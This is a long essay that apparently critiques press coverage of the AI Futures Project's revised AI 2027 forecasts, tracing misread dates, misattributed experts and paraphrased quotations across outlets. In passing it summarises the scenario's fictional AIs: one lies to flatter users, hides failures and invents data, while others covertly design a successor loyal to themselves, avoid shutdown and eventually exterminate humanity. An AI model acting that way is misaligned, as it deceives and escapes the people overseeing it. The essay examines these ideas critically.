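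Well-informed people made the same arithmetic mistake as she did. In the comments on the group's announcement, a long post about modelling, one reader praised the honesty of "the shift from 2027 to 2031". Another took the headline to mean a four-year delay and said that such a drastic slowdown had reduced their trust in the forecasters. Kokotajlo told the first reader that "for me the shift is more like from 2027 to 2029". He corrected the second date but not the first, although in another reply on the same page he gave his median at publication as 2028. The reporter's mistake is forgivable, since Kokotajlo himself slipped back to 2027 as the starting point.

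This defence works much better for the dates than for the doomsday claim, because the December post gave no reason to think that the group had recalculated when humanity would die.

### Whether reading on repairs a misleading headline

The defence also assumes that people who read the whole article will trust the body over the headline when the two conflict. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*. They studied headlines that stress a secondary point of the article instead of its main one, without being false.

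Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the experiment, in which 51 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories on subjects such as burglary rates. In each story the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen by more over the long term. Half of the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate". The other half saw one that picked out the small rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Everyone read the same facts. On a quiz about those facts, students with the matching headline scored 58% on average and those with the misleading one scored 46%.

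That is a loss of about a fifth, among people who had read the correct information minutes earlier. The psychologists offered two explanations: a headline affects how people interpret what follows, and people struggle to update their memory after forming a wrong first impression. The misleading headlines also affected the inferences readers drew. In opinion pieces, unlike news stories, the headline had no effect on memory, perhaps because readers are more wary of opinion.

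A second experiment, with 47 students, paired a news report of a crime with a photograph of one of the people involved. The headline and first paragraph were sometimes about someone else. When they were about the culprit, students rated the faces of victims and other innocent people less favourably, applying the headline's tone to people it didn't describe.

These are small samples from one university, and burglary figures are a very different subject from superintelligence. Even students with an accurate headline got more than two-fifths of the quiz wrong. Still, the Guardian's article resembles the burglary stories in that its main finding is a later date for automated coding, but its headline is about something else. The Guardian's headline is probably more misleading, because "Number of Burglaries Going Up" was at least true of the short term.

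Two experiments by Rich and Zaragoza are also relevant to the clause in the fourteenth paragraph. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* compared misinformation that a news story states outright with misinformation that it only implies. According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, some participants read explicitly that a son was a suspect in a crime, while others read an account that only hinted at his guilt. A correction then reduced both groups' reliance on the false account, but much less among those who had read only the hint. The second experiment found the same pattern with a stronger correction that pointed to evidence against someone else. Rich and Zaragoza suspect that people hold on to a conclusion more firmly when they have had to work it out themselves.

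The Guardian never stated that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity for a particular year. Readers had to infer it from the word "delays" and the year in the scenario's name, and Rich and Zaragoza found that this sort of inference is hard to correct. Participants in their study received an explicit correction, but the Guardian's readers learned only that the new forecast had no date for extinction. They had to notice for themselves that the old date had come from a story.

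## The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post

Dan Haygarth interviewed one outside expert when he covered the same forecasts for The Independent, and the paper based its headline on a remark by that expert, whereas The Guardian's headline did not draw on any of its three. The headline of The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* ends with the words "expert warns in 'doom timeline'", which reads as if the expert had drawn up the timeline himself. The expert was Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford who specialises in AI safety and governance. He was commenting on the AI Futures Project's work from outside, and he told the paper that he did not agree with the project's timeline.

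### The expert in the headline

Haygarth's opening sentence continues the confusion. In it, an unnamed expert has given a warning "as" a so-called doom timeline has changed, and only that word connects the two events. Haygarth first names a member of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, in the seventh paragraph. Barez does not appear until the fourteenth. Anyone wondering who the expert was would probably have assumed it was Kokotajlo long before then. The quotation marks around "doom timeline" don't help either, because nobody in the article uses the phrase. The closest phrase is the Guardian's "timeline for AI doom".

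Barez's remark to the paper was conditional. If people fail to work out alignment (making an AI's aims match what its developers intend) and fail to make the system safe, he said, "it could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds". He added that how far away this was, and how likely, was "an open question". The headline kept the "could" but left out the condition. With the condition included, the remark is compatible with almost any forecast, even that the danger is improbable and a century away. Barez said that no expert really disagreed with it. That is a sweeping claim about a whole field, and the article offers no other evidence for it, but it is much easier to accept than the claim in the headline.

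Haygarth reports that Barez disagreed with the timeline, but does not say whether he thought the dates too early or too late, or whether he meant the old dates or the new ones. Barez did say that AI's abilities were advancing far faster than safety measures, and compared their acceleration to the "speed of light", which is odd because he is the main expert in a story about a delay. He also thought it hard to put any timeline on the technology, so he may have objected to setting dates at all.

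Most of the interview is about gradual disempowerment rather than extinction. Barez calls this "the real problem", in which people rely on AI more and more and lose the ability to think and act for themselves. An AI that drafts an email on request today might later write it according to its own values, send it and watch the inbox for a reply. "Last technology" could therefore mean that people are dead or that they are no longer the ones who build things. Readers who see the phrase next to the word "doom" will assume the first, although much of what Barez said fits the second better. His worry is closer to the middle of the scenario's race ending, when the American government comes to trust Agent-5, than to the biological weapons at the end.

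### One word for a story and a forecast

Haygarth calls AI 2027 a research project, a study and a model. Calling it a model is confusing because AI 2027 is a story, while the December update was a model. According to the standfirst, a model "has been delayed", but the model had already come out and only the dates in it were later.

In the tenth paragraph, human extinction is "the model's more drastic possible outcome", with AI wiping out humanity at the start of the next decade to make room for its infrastructure. In the eleventh, the "updated AI Futures model" gives no date for AI's domination of mankind. Together, these sentences suggest that the group had been calculating when AI would destroy humanity and had now stopped, although the old date came from the plot of AI 2027.

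The Independent was more careful elsewhere. It gave 2027 as the "most likely" year for automated coding, and described the destruction of humanity as one outcome of the scenario, at about the right date. But it got some of the plot wrong. Haygarth describes an all-powerful AI that, by 2030, has built itself around the goal of making the world safe for itself. In the scenario, before the end of 2027, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. A reader of Haygarth's version would miss how early the human characters lose control, and that they lose it by letting a suspect AI design the next one.

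### Around 2030, and about three years

Haygarth quoted more of Kokotajlo's post on X than the Guardian had, including his own forecast of "around 2030". The Guardian had only placed the November post next to the December dates, but Haygarth introduced it with the words "Explaining the revision". The post began with "Yep!" because Kokotajlo was agreeing with someone else's observation that AI was running behind the scenario. Both newspapers started quoting after that word, which made his reply look like an announcement. In the full text, which the AI Futures Project later reproduced, Kokotajlo ends by calling "around 2030" "what I say these days", which suggests the forecast was not new.

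The post also does not specify what is due around 2030. The group's history of its forecasts lists the date under AGI, but Haygarth's readers had no way of knowing that. Haygarth had just written about automated coding and superintelligence, and in the next sentence he turned to the AI that, in the scenario, eliminates threats to itself by 2030. Kokotajlo's new date for AGI happened to fall in the same year as the scenario's old date for extinction. Anyone who took "around 2030" as the revised date for doom would then read that the original scenario already had it happening by 2030.

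Altogether the article contains four dates, and they come from different places:

| In The Independent | What the date most probably was |
|---|---|
| 2027, the most likely year for automated coding | The authors' mode when they published AI 2027 |
| "Around 2030", Kokotajlo's prediction | His median for AGI in November 2025 |
| The 2030s, for autonomous coding | The new model's result with Lifland's inputs |
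| 2034, for superintelligence | One run of the model with each of Lifland's inputs at its median |

Haygarth described the change as "about a three-year delay to the process" and, in the same sentence, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. That is seven years after the 2027 date he had given for the original scenario a few paragraphs earlier.

The three-year figure probably has one of two sources. In the group's comparison of its models, using Lifland's inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from September 2028 to December 2031, a little over three years, if the old model's doublings were steady. Three years is also the difference between the scenario's 2027, which is a mode, and Kokotajlo's "around 2030", which is a median. Neither difference concerns superintelligence, and no single process in the article moved by three years.

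It would have been fairly accurate to write that the project's leader had expected AGI in about 2028 when the scenario came out and now expected it around 2030. Haygarth gave only the 2030 date.

### The short version and UNILAD Tech

The Independent also ran a five-point bulletin, *Expert issues dire AI warning and ‘doom timeline’*. Its headline removes the remaining ambiguity by wrongly attributing both the warning and the timeline to one expert. The points name Kokotajlo and Barez separately, so anyone who read past the headline could work out that there were two people. But they omit Barez's disagreement with the timeline, which makes him seem to support it.

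The bulletin reports Barez's warning better than the long article's headline did, because it restores the condition that safety and alignment go badly. It is less faithful to Kokotajlo, dropping his "around 2030" and his statement that the new forecast has no date for AI's domination of humanity. It also says he noted that AI appears to be progressing "slower than initially anticipated", when he had written that things were going slower than *the scenario*, not slower than he had expected. He did push his expectations back during 2025, so the bulletin's statement isn't false. But it leads readers to measure the change from 2027, a mistake they might have avoided if the bulletin had included the next sentence of his post.

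On 7 January the technology news site UNILAD Tech ran a version that merged Barez and the forecasters into one expert who publishes a doom timeline. Barez, not Kokotajlo, gave the warning, and he disagreed with the timeline Kokotajlo had worked on. A literal reading of The Independent's headline would have been enough to produce this mistake. The merger also makes the story look better supported than it was. Readers of the long article could learn that an Oxford specialist doubted the forecast, but the merged version turns that specialist into the forecaster.

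### The Daily Mirror's countdown

The Daily Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The Guardian had written of a "possible" destruction and The Independent of what AI "could" be. The Mirror dropped even those qualifiers and treated the end as certain. Its headline also left out what made the December update news, which was that the dates were later than before. The phrase "how long is left" would have fit earlier, later or unchanged dates.

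No forecast by the AI Futures Project could have supplied a figure for how long humanity had left. A reporter looking for one in January 2026 could have found two dates. One of the scenario's two endings kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about four and a half years later. The forecasting website showed 2034, eight years away, but that was a date for superintelligence, not for anyone's death. The AI Futures Project complained that the Mirror had presented the site's default prediction as Kokotajlo's view. If so, at least one of the article's dates came from a model run with inputs chosen by Lifland rather than by Kokotajlo, the article's expert. The complaint does not establish which figure, if any, the Mirror gave for the time left.

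"Exactly" is even harder to defend than "end of humanity". The group took extinction seriously, but its forecasts were never exact. The middle 80% of Lifland's forecast for the automated coder spans about 58 years, and that milestone comes well before superintelligence. Predicting a date for extinction would also require estimating the time from automated coding to superintelligence, the time from superintelligence to extinction, and the chance that extinction never happens, each of which adds uncertainty.

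A reader of the AI Futures Project's later correction asked how the group's estimate of the chance of doom had changed. In the comments on the forum copy, the writer replied that they tracked that number less closely than timelines and the speed of AI's later progress. Over several years, they said, bad news about how governments and companies were handling AI had roughly cancelled out good news about technical safety, so the chance of catastrophe had stayed about the same while the dates moved. The phrase "doom timeline" combines the date with the chance of catastrophe, and a reader who hears that the timeline has lengthened may well think the danger has shrunk.

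### The Washington Post's "few more years"

One copy of the correction also lists a Washington Post piece headlined "The world has a few more years". Two other copies omit it from the list but still include the claim that the Post made errors. The headline's dry tone suggests a column or an editorial more than a news report, but neither the headline nor the group's complaint confirms which it was. The type of article would make some difference, because misleading headlines did not affect students' memory of opinion pieces in the Australian experiment.

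According to the AI Futures Project's complaint, the Post arrived at a delay by comparing the group's old most likely year (the mode) with two newer dates, one from the model with median inputs and one from Kokotajlo's post on X. The comparison with his X post is more tempting because both dates seem to be his. It gives a delay of three years, from 2027 to around 2030, but roughly a third of that comes from switching from his mode to his median.

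The group accused only the Post of using Kokotajlo's post in this way. That seems lenient towards The Independent, where Haygarth reported 2027 as the most likely year and then wrote that Kokotajlo's prediction would "now" be around 2030. Kokotajlo's post made this mistake easy for both papers, because it gave a date without naming a milestone or using the word "median". Even the group described the date loosely in its complaint, as a prediction for the superhuman coder or AGI.

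In the Post's headline, "a few" is a fair description of two or three years, but "has" is a bigger problem, because a median of 2030 leaves an even chance that AGI comes sooner and the years until then are not guaranteed. The headline also treats the arrival of a very capable AI as the end of the world, as the Guardian's does.

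## The claim that Kokotajlo predicted human extinction by 2027

The Daily Mirror and The Washington Post treated the arrival of powerful AI as the end of the world, but neither put a year in its headline. The American business magazine Inc. included the year in its headline, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026). The article begins, "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." It was out by 19 January, when a blog reposted it in full.

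Kokotajlo did not predict human extinction by 2027. Saying that he did means treating a scenario as a prediction, ignoring the ending in which people survive, dating the deaths more than three years too early and reading "most likely" as "certain".

The article looks like a condensed version of the Guardian's report. It includes the same remark by Malcolm Murray about jagged AI performance, Gary Marcus's dismissal and Sam Altman's goal for March 2028. But Sheridan left out the Guardian's statements that 2027 was a "most likely" year, that extinction was one possible ending and that it came in mid-2030. The Guardian also said that the new forecast contained no date for humanity's destruction, which Sheridan changed to say that Kokotajlo now "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity". Coming just after a sentence about the authors "going back on their predictions", this suggests that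 in 2025 he thought he did know.

### A story with two endings

Calling the scenario a prediction is the most forgivable of the mistakes, since AI 2027 itself says "We predict" and asks people to judge its accuracy later. But the same introduction calls the story "one of many possible futures" and offers thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, which it describes as impossible but still worth attempting, just as the American military games out a conflict over Taiwan.

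The war game comparison is only a partial defence. An officer who writes a detailed war game set in 2027 hasn't predicted a war that year, but needn't think one likely either, whereas *AI 2027* was its authors' best guess. The press could fairly have reported that they had predicted something like this course of events, with the dates uncertain, but Inc. told its readers that they had "announced" an outcome.

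Those readers also could not have guessed that the scenario has a second ending, in which humanity survives. In the *Summary* on the scenario's website, the American company brings in outside researchers and switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can follow. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The committee could have used it to seize permanent power, but mostly uses it well, and the story closes with growing prosperity and rockets launching.

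The authors found the extinction ending more plausible than the other ending, so a reporter could reasonably have called it the outcome they feared most and probably the one they thought more likely. That description would still omit the other ending, which they wrote to show how people might stay in control.

### The missing three years

Sheridan writes in the second sentence that AI 2027 announced that unrestrained AI would reach superintelligence by April 2027 and "consequently destroy humanity". The word "consequently" leaves out most of the scenario's plot.

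| Event | Date in Inc. | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over coding | none given | March 2027 |
| Superintelligence | April 2027 | by December 2027 |
| Destruction of humanity | April 2027 | mid-2030, in one ending |

Inc. has the world ending in April 2027. In the *AI 2027* chapter for that month, OpenBrain's safety team is trying to give Agent-3 the right goals, with mixed results. Agent-3, the most dangerous AI in the story at that point, is a very fast programmer. It tells white lies to flatter its users, covers up evidence of failure and, before its honesty training, sometimes invents data. But *AI 2027* describes it as "not adversarial", meaning that it isn't scheming against the company, and as not smarter than all humans.

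AI 2027 leaves a long gap between superintelligence and extinction because an AI that killed everyone in 2027 would have nobody to run the power stations. Alexander explained this in the Astral Codex Ten post that launched the scenario, where he wrote that a misaligned AI could move against humans "as early as 2030", once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The 2030 date was therefore in the launch post as well as at the end of the long scenario.

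In the race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup by December 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence through ordinary politics. During 2028 it directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. Its successor, Consensus-1, waits even longer to be sure of winning.

AI 2027 forecasts a wait between the two dates. Someone who instead expects a superintelligence to kill everyone within days may find that wait implausible and see little difference between the dates.

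Sheridan's date for superintelligence, April 2027, is less far-fetched than her date for extinction. AI 2027 treated it as plausible that AI's rise during 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower than in its story. At five times the speed, the twelve months would shrink to about ten weeks, so a rise that began on schedule in January would be over by the middle of March 2027. At a fifth of the speed, it would last until the end of 2031. April 2027 is therefore near the early end of the plausible range for superintelligence. AI 2027 gave no such range for extinction.

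### Where "April" may have come from

Sheridan cites no source for the month, and *AI 2027* does not support it. The simplest explanation is a slip. The scenario came out in April 2025, and Sheridan mentions that month in the same sentence as "by April 2027", so Sheridan may have combined the month of publication with the year in the title.

Another possible source of the claim is the *Summary*, which a reporter in a hurry would probably open. Its diagram marks April, July and October within 2027, and one of the first events on it is OpenBrain automating coding. The text below has headings for 2025, 2026 and 2027, followed by the two endings, which have no dates. The AI releases its bioweapon "once a sufficient number of robots have been built", and the year 2030 never appears. Anyone who read only this page would have learned that the AI kills everybody, but would have had no reason to think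 it took until 2030.

Both explanations are guesses, and the second explains the year better than the month. But it does point to a fault in how the group presented its work. The full scenario clearly dates the massacre, but the short version, written for people who wouldn't read the full one, omits the date.

### From most likely to certain

Kokotajlo had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%, so he thought it more likely than not that AGI would not arrive by then. Extinction would require much more to happen after AGI, and AI 2027 treats the later parts of its scenario as less certain than the earlier ones.

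AI 2027 warns, in a box before the 2027 chapters, that its forecast up to the end of 2026 is "substantially more grounded" than what follows. Another box, just before the endings split, explains that from there on the authors are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The extinction comes more than two and a half years after that point in the scenario. Inc. gave a specific month for it, although it was the event whose timing the authors had the least reason to trust.

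Sheridan ends by saying that the arrival and abilities of superintelligence are now "far murkier" than the scenario once suggested. The forecast had moved, but it had been uncertain from the start.

### Seven years later

The article then credits Kokotajlo with another forecast that wasn't his. "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034," Sheridan wrote. That date came from the forecasting website, using Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was December 2030, and he would have put superintelligence later, so 2034 may not be very far from the date he would have given. But the Guardian had attributed the date to the new forecast, and Inc. attributed it to Kokotajlo himself.

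When the AI Futures Project complained about the coverage, it accused Inc. only of implying that the group had been confident about 2027. It left Inc. off its list of publications that had attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, although Inc. had done so more plainly than most.

Together, the two dates make it look as if Kokotajlo had pushed his prediction back seven years, from April 2027 to 2034, and had also replaced extinction with superintelligence. The second half of the headline, "Now He's Changing His Timeline", gives the impression that he had never changed it before, though he had been revising it for years. The AI Futures Project's history of his medians for AGI begins at roughly 2070 in 2018, a figure reconstructed from an answer he gave on the forecasting site Metaculus. His median fell to about 2050 in early 2020 and to 2030 by that November, reached 2027 at the end of 2022,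 and then rose again. In January 2026 it was within about a year of his late 2020 median.

Even the slippage since publication had already been disclosed. In July 2025, *AI 2027* added a note next to its explanation of the superhuman coder, saying that updates to the forecast had pushed its median back by a year and a half.

### Other headlines about 2027

Other outlets also linked 2027 with the end of the world, though more vaguely than Inc. On 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End". It described him as revisiting a prediction and his group as "backpedaling" from an "apocalyptic" timeline. Like Inc., it treated a scenario as a prediction. However, the later date it reported was for fully autonomous coding, which is the forecast the new model had actually changed.

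The Week ran the headline *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* over an article that quotes the technology writer Steven Levy's view that such fears may be overblown. A headline like that makes people associate 2027 with an apocalypse but doesn't attribute the date to anybody.

An earlier example shows how strongly the title could influence the dates in press coverage. In July 2025, Cityview (2025), a magazine in Des Moines, Iowa, also treated the scenario as a prediction. Its headline gave the year as 2030, which is correct for the extinction in the race ending, but the article quotes a passage in which humans "realize they are obsolete" and dates it to 2027, the year in the title. In the scenario, that passage belongs to late 2029.

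Journalists could have avoided these errors while writing for a general audience. When Douthat introduced his interview with Kokotajlo in May 2025, he told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", bringing a strange utopia or else threatening to kill everyone. His introduction was alarming, but it kept the "may", included both outcomes, and correctly tied 2027 to the machine god's arrival rather than to human extinction.

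### What Kokotajlo believes about the danger

Kokotajlo is very worried about AI, even though the 2027 date attributed to him is wrong. According to the blurb for a later interview, which Sobat reproduces in *No one is ready for what's coming*, he believes there is "a 70% chance AI leads to human extinction". The wording is a promoter's, and extinction is a narrower claim than catastrophe, which could also mean that people survive but permanently lose control. Still, the figure is much closer to a statement of his fears than anything in the Inc. article, and it has no year attached.

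In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave "something like 50% chance that the point of no return" would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project uses this as evidence of when he expected AGI. A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome, and everyone may still be alive when it passes. The race ending of AI 2027 also has one, around December 2027.

A 70% chance that AI causes human extinction is compatible with almost no chance that it does so by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of AGI by then. If the 70% applied in full to those early arrivals, an assumption generous to Inc., there would be roughly a 28% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and kills everyone at some later point. For extinction to happen in 2027, the AI would also have to skip the years of factory-building that the scenario allows for. If it takes anything like that long, the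 chance for 2027 is close to zero.

Kokotajlo also does not treat the outcome as settled. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that he and his co-authors had called for the major powers to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework". He and his co-authors knew that governments might well ignore them but still thought the deal worth recommending.

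## How the story changed in reprints and rewrites abroad

Several outlets, including Inc., reworked The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026). UNILAD Tech merged two experts into one, and other sites changed dates, milestones and quotations. Many followed the original so closely that the changes are easy to see side by side. Searches favour English-language pages that repeat the original's names and phrases, so these examples do not show how common each change was.

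### A reprint behind a paywall

The Irish Examiner barely changed the body of the Guardian's article, but it replaced the standfirst. The Guardian's standfirst gave Kokotajlo's view that progress towards AGI was "somewhat slower" than first predicted. That was not quite what he had written, but it made clear that the story was about the pace of AI. The Examiner instead used the paragraph in which a superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity, and printed it again in the body.

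The repetition mattered more because of the paper's paywall. Readers who had used up their free articles saw only the headline, the standfirst and two paragraphs before the Irish Examiner asked them to subscribe. They read about the destruction of humanity three times and "AI doom" once, but saw nothing about a "most likely" year or a second possible ending, and weren't told that the new forecast gave no extinction date. The best defence of the original article is that anyone who finished it could reject the headline, but these readers couldn't finish it. Even the Australian students who did badly after a misleading headline had read the correct facts, which these readers couldn't see.

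The Guardian had already shortened one of the caveats. A picture caption quotes Kokotajlo as writing "Our timelines … are a bit longer still," which leaves out his statement that those timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. The full sentence appears much further down the article.

### One letter and five years

The original report correctly gave the scenario's extinction date as "mid-2030", but TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gives it as "the mid-2030s", about five years later. Because the article dates superintelligence to 2034, readers could easily mistake the wrong extinction date for part of the new forecast.

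The subheading, "Doomer scenario timelane [sic] pushed back to 2030", makes matters worse. Nothing in the article moves to 2030, which was the scenario's original date for the extinction. The subheading's date for the delayed doom is also several years earlier than the date the article later gives for the doom before the delay.

TechCentral.ie credits the text to Business AM, a Belgian business news site, and parts of it read as if the story had been translated out of English and back again. In this version, the superintelligence "overtakes" world leaders instead of outfoxing them, and AI companies aim at "AI-suitable research" instead of AI that can do AI research. An extra "s" could easily have slipped in during such a translation, though it could also be a typing error.

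The same slip appears in a blog post of 22 January, *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), which treats the scenario as newly released and never mentions the revision. The post argues that the exact date matters less than critics suppose, and invites them to add twenty years and see whether they feel much better. It also grants that extra time would help people prepare. Although its writer apparently hadn't heard of the revision, the post responds to the idea of a delay more thoughtfully than most of the news rewrites did.

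Two other rewrites handled the date differently. NextWave AI's *Leading AI Expert Pushes Back Timeline for Potential Threat to Humanity*, an undated newsletter, says the original scenario had AI eliminating humanity "by the early 2030s". That is more vague than wrong, but the newsletter uses the same phrase for the new date by which AI will code unaided, so the two dates appear to be the same. Unboxed AI's *AI Apocalypse Timeline Pushed Back* (2026) kept the correct date but used a more lurid title and dropped the words showing that extinction was only one possible ending.

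| Outlet | Extinction in the original scenario | What readers learn about other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian and Irish Examiner | mid-2030 | It happens "in one possible ending" |
| Unboxed AI | mid-2030 | Nothing |
| NextWave AI | early 2030s | It is one of the "most alarming versions" |
| TechCentral.ie | mid-2030s | It is "one possible outcome" |
| *The AI 2027 Scenario* | mid-2030s | The scenario is one "among many" |
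| Sheridan, in Inc. | April 2027 | Nothing |
| eWeek | no date | Humanity survives in an alternate ending |

Madeline Clarke, writing in eWeek, was the only one of these rewriters to describe the other ending, which the original report had left out. In her rough summary, governments intervene, international agreements limit AI development, and developers keep their systems understandable and in line with human values. She also mentioned Kokotajlo's successful 2021 forecast. Both details suggest that she had looked beyond the newspaper.

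### The missing extinction date

Most of the rewrites kept the most useful fact in the original, that the new forecast had no date for the destruction of humanity, but they reworded it. Unboxed AI wrote that the forecast "omits" a specific prediction, NextWave AI wrote that the projection was "avoiding" one, and TechCentral.ie wrote that the revision "sidelines speculation" about the timing. All three wordings suggest that the group had a date and chose to withhold it.

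The change is clearest in The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, a short summary with a list of key points. According to one of them, the revised forecast "no longer includes a date" for large-scale harm to people. The story that included a date is still online, with the date unchanged.

The summary's headline replaces the original's "destruction" with "harm", which is gentler but no more accurate. "Harm" is much broader and includes the great deal of damage that an AI far short of superintelligence could do. The December update gave no reason to expect that sort of harm later than before.

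NewsBytes, an Indian news site, asked when AI would destroy humanity and said an expert "has a guess", but its text reported that the forecast didn't offer one. In eWeek, Clarke wrote that the update did not try to predict "if or when" AI might destroy humanity, whereas the original story said only "when".

### New words inside the quotation marks

Clarke quoted the original's three outside experts in the same order and making the same points, but the words between the quotation marks are different:

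| Speaker | The Guardian | eWeek |
|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Murray, on what AI needs | "a lot of more practical skills" | "a lot more practical, real-world skills" |
| Murray, on inertia | "enormous inertia in the real world" | "enormous inertia in society — institutions, infrastructure, politics" |
| Henry Papadatos, on present AI | "quite general already" | "already quite general, but in messy, incomplete ways" |
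| Andrea Castagna, on using a superintelligent computer | "doesn't mean you can integrate it into the strategic documents" | "can't just drop" it into "military or government structures" |
| Castagna, on the world | "a lot more complicated than that" | "much more complicated than the scenarios people imagine" |

It is much more likely that Clarke paraphrased the quotations and left the quotation marks on than that she interviewed all three people again. Her article came out a day after the original and mentions no interviews, and Papadatos would have had to bring up chess and Go a second time.

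Murray's words changed least in meaning, though a list of three obstacles he hadn't given was added. The change to Papadatos's words is more serious. He had been describing how general AI systems already are. The added phrase "messy, incomplete ways" has him also complaining about what they can't do, which better suits a story about slow progress. Castagna's doubt about a set of strategic documents became a doubt about the whole machinery of government. That is a stronger argument against the scenario than the original, and Castagna may well agree with it, but there is no evidence that Castagna said it.

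Outlets with lurid headlines did not necessarily misquote people. Unboxed AI used "AI Apocalypse" in its headline but quoted the experts accurately and marked a cut in Papadatos's remark with an ellipsis.

### What became of "most likely"

The original report had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and added that some of the team had longer timelines. In eWeek, Clarke instead reported Kokotajlo as saying that 2027 had been "only a central estimate". That term usually means the middle of a forecaster's range, so Clarke had replaced the mode with something close to the median, the reading that the authors had expressly ruled out in their November note to *AI 2027*.

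She also attached the phrase to a post in which Kokotajlo had written that his group's timelines were longer than 2027. But she then wrote, correctly, that the year had never been "the certainty that many assumed", a point Inc. did not give its readers.

TechCentral.ie kept the caveat in wording that is harder to fault, calling the 2027 date "a probabilistic estimate rather than a definitive forecast". The phrase is vague enough to describe a mode, the single most likely year. However, the article leaves out both the colleagues with longer timelines and Kokotajlo's own statement, so its readers learned that 2027 was uncertain but not that the authors leaned towards a later date.

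NextWave AI combined the two statements. It reported that Kokotajlo noted that "some team members already believed the estimates were optimistic" when the scenario came out. He had written "our timelines", which included his own. The newsletter took "some among them" from the reporter's sentence and put it into his post, which makes it seem that he believed in 2027 while his colleagues had doubts. "Optimistic" is also an odd word for predicting the early arrival of a technology he thinks may kill everybody.

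Jessica Liu, an intern reporter at the technology news site Blue Tech Wave Media, was the only rewriter to attach a warning to the new dates. In *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline, pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s*, Liu (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo considered even the revised timeline inherently uncertain. The original report has no such warning, but it matches the "lots of uncertainty though" at the end of his post, which The Independent had printed.

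### The same dates for different milestones

As the story passed from site to site, the dates stayed the same while the milestones attached to them moved:

| Outlet | Early 2030s | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, 6 January | Autonomous coding | Superintelligence |
| eWeek, 7 January | Autonomous AI research | Superintelligence |
| Liu, 9 January | AGI | Superintelligence |

Liu's article also mentions autonomous coding and AI research, but her opening summary gives the early 2030s as Kokotajlo's new date for AGI. She may have worked from Clarke's version, since both articles put superintelligence "closer to" 2034 and list planning and reasoning among AI's weaknesses, and the original does neither. If so, each writer made a small change to her source that looked harmless, but together the changes turned a date for the automation of programming into a date for human-level AI.

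Liu's date for AGI happened to be close to Kokotajlo's own, but her starting point, "by 2027", was a year too early.

Liu and TechCentral.ie both led with superintelligence instead of doom, which made their headlines better. Liu didn't mention extinction at all, so her readers wouldn't have thought that Kokotajlo had predicted a later date for it. But they might have been confused about his attitude, because "superintelligence hopes" makes him sound as if he wants superintelligence and is disappointed by the delay.

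The explanation for the delay also changed in the rewrites. In the original report, Murray said that forecasters were changing their minds because AI performance is jagged. Liu gave "jagged" progress as a reason Kokotajlo and his collaborators had changed theirs, and NextWave AI wrote that they acknowledged progress was "more uneven and unpredictable than expected". The group had attributed most of the change to corrections in its model. A rewriter who cuts Murray's name but keeps his argument is likely to attribute it to Kokotajlo.

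By October the story had changed further. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on the site Auton AI News, Voss (2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. This turned the date for superintelligence into a date for AGI, and a change of two or three years in Kokotajlo's own median into one of seven. The word "median" made the new date look more exact than anything in the January reports.

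Voss gave slow real-world development and "practical scaling limits" as Kokotajlo's reasons. The second is partly right, because slower expected growth in computing power and staff accounted for about a year of the change in Lifland's dates. As support, the article cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites a 2024 complaint by François Chollet, the creator of a well-known AI reasoning test, that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Both predate the scenario, so neither can show that anything had changed since it was written.

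### Other languages

Searches in French, German, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Chinese turn up no January 2026 article about the revision. One may still exist, and the Business AM text could have been written first in Dutch or French. The French and German editions of eWeek both carry Clarke's article in English, and the French edition places a notice in French about editorial independence above it.

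Articles in other languages appeared later in the year, prompted by other events. Their headlines are about the danger itself, not a delayed forecast or a delayed end of the world. Novinky.cz's *AI povede k vyhynutí lidstva, varoval odborník* (2026), a Czech article from July, means "AI will lead to the extinction of humanity, an expert has warned". The full page title softens this by adding that the expert has a plan to prevent it. A new and more hopeful vision from Kokotajlo prompted the article, but the introduction describes AI 2027 as a forecast in which AI and great-power rivalry "soon" wipe out humanity.

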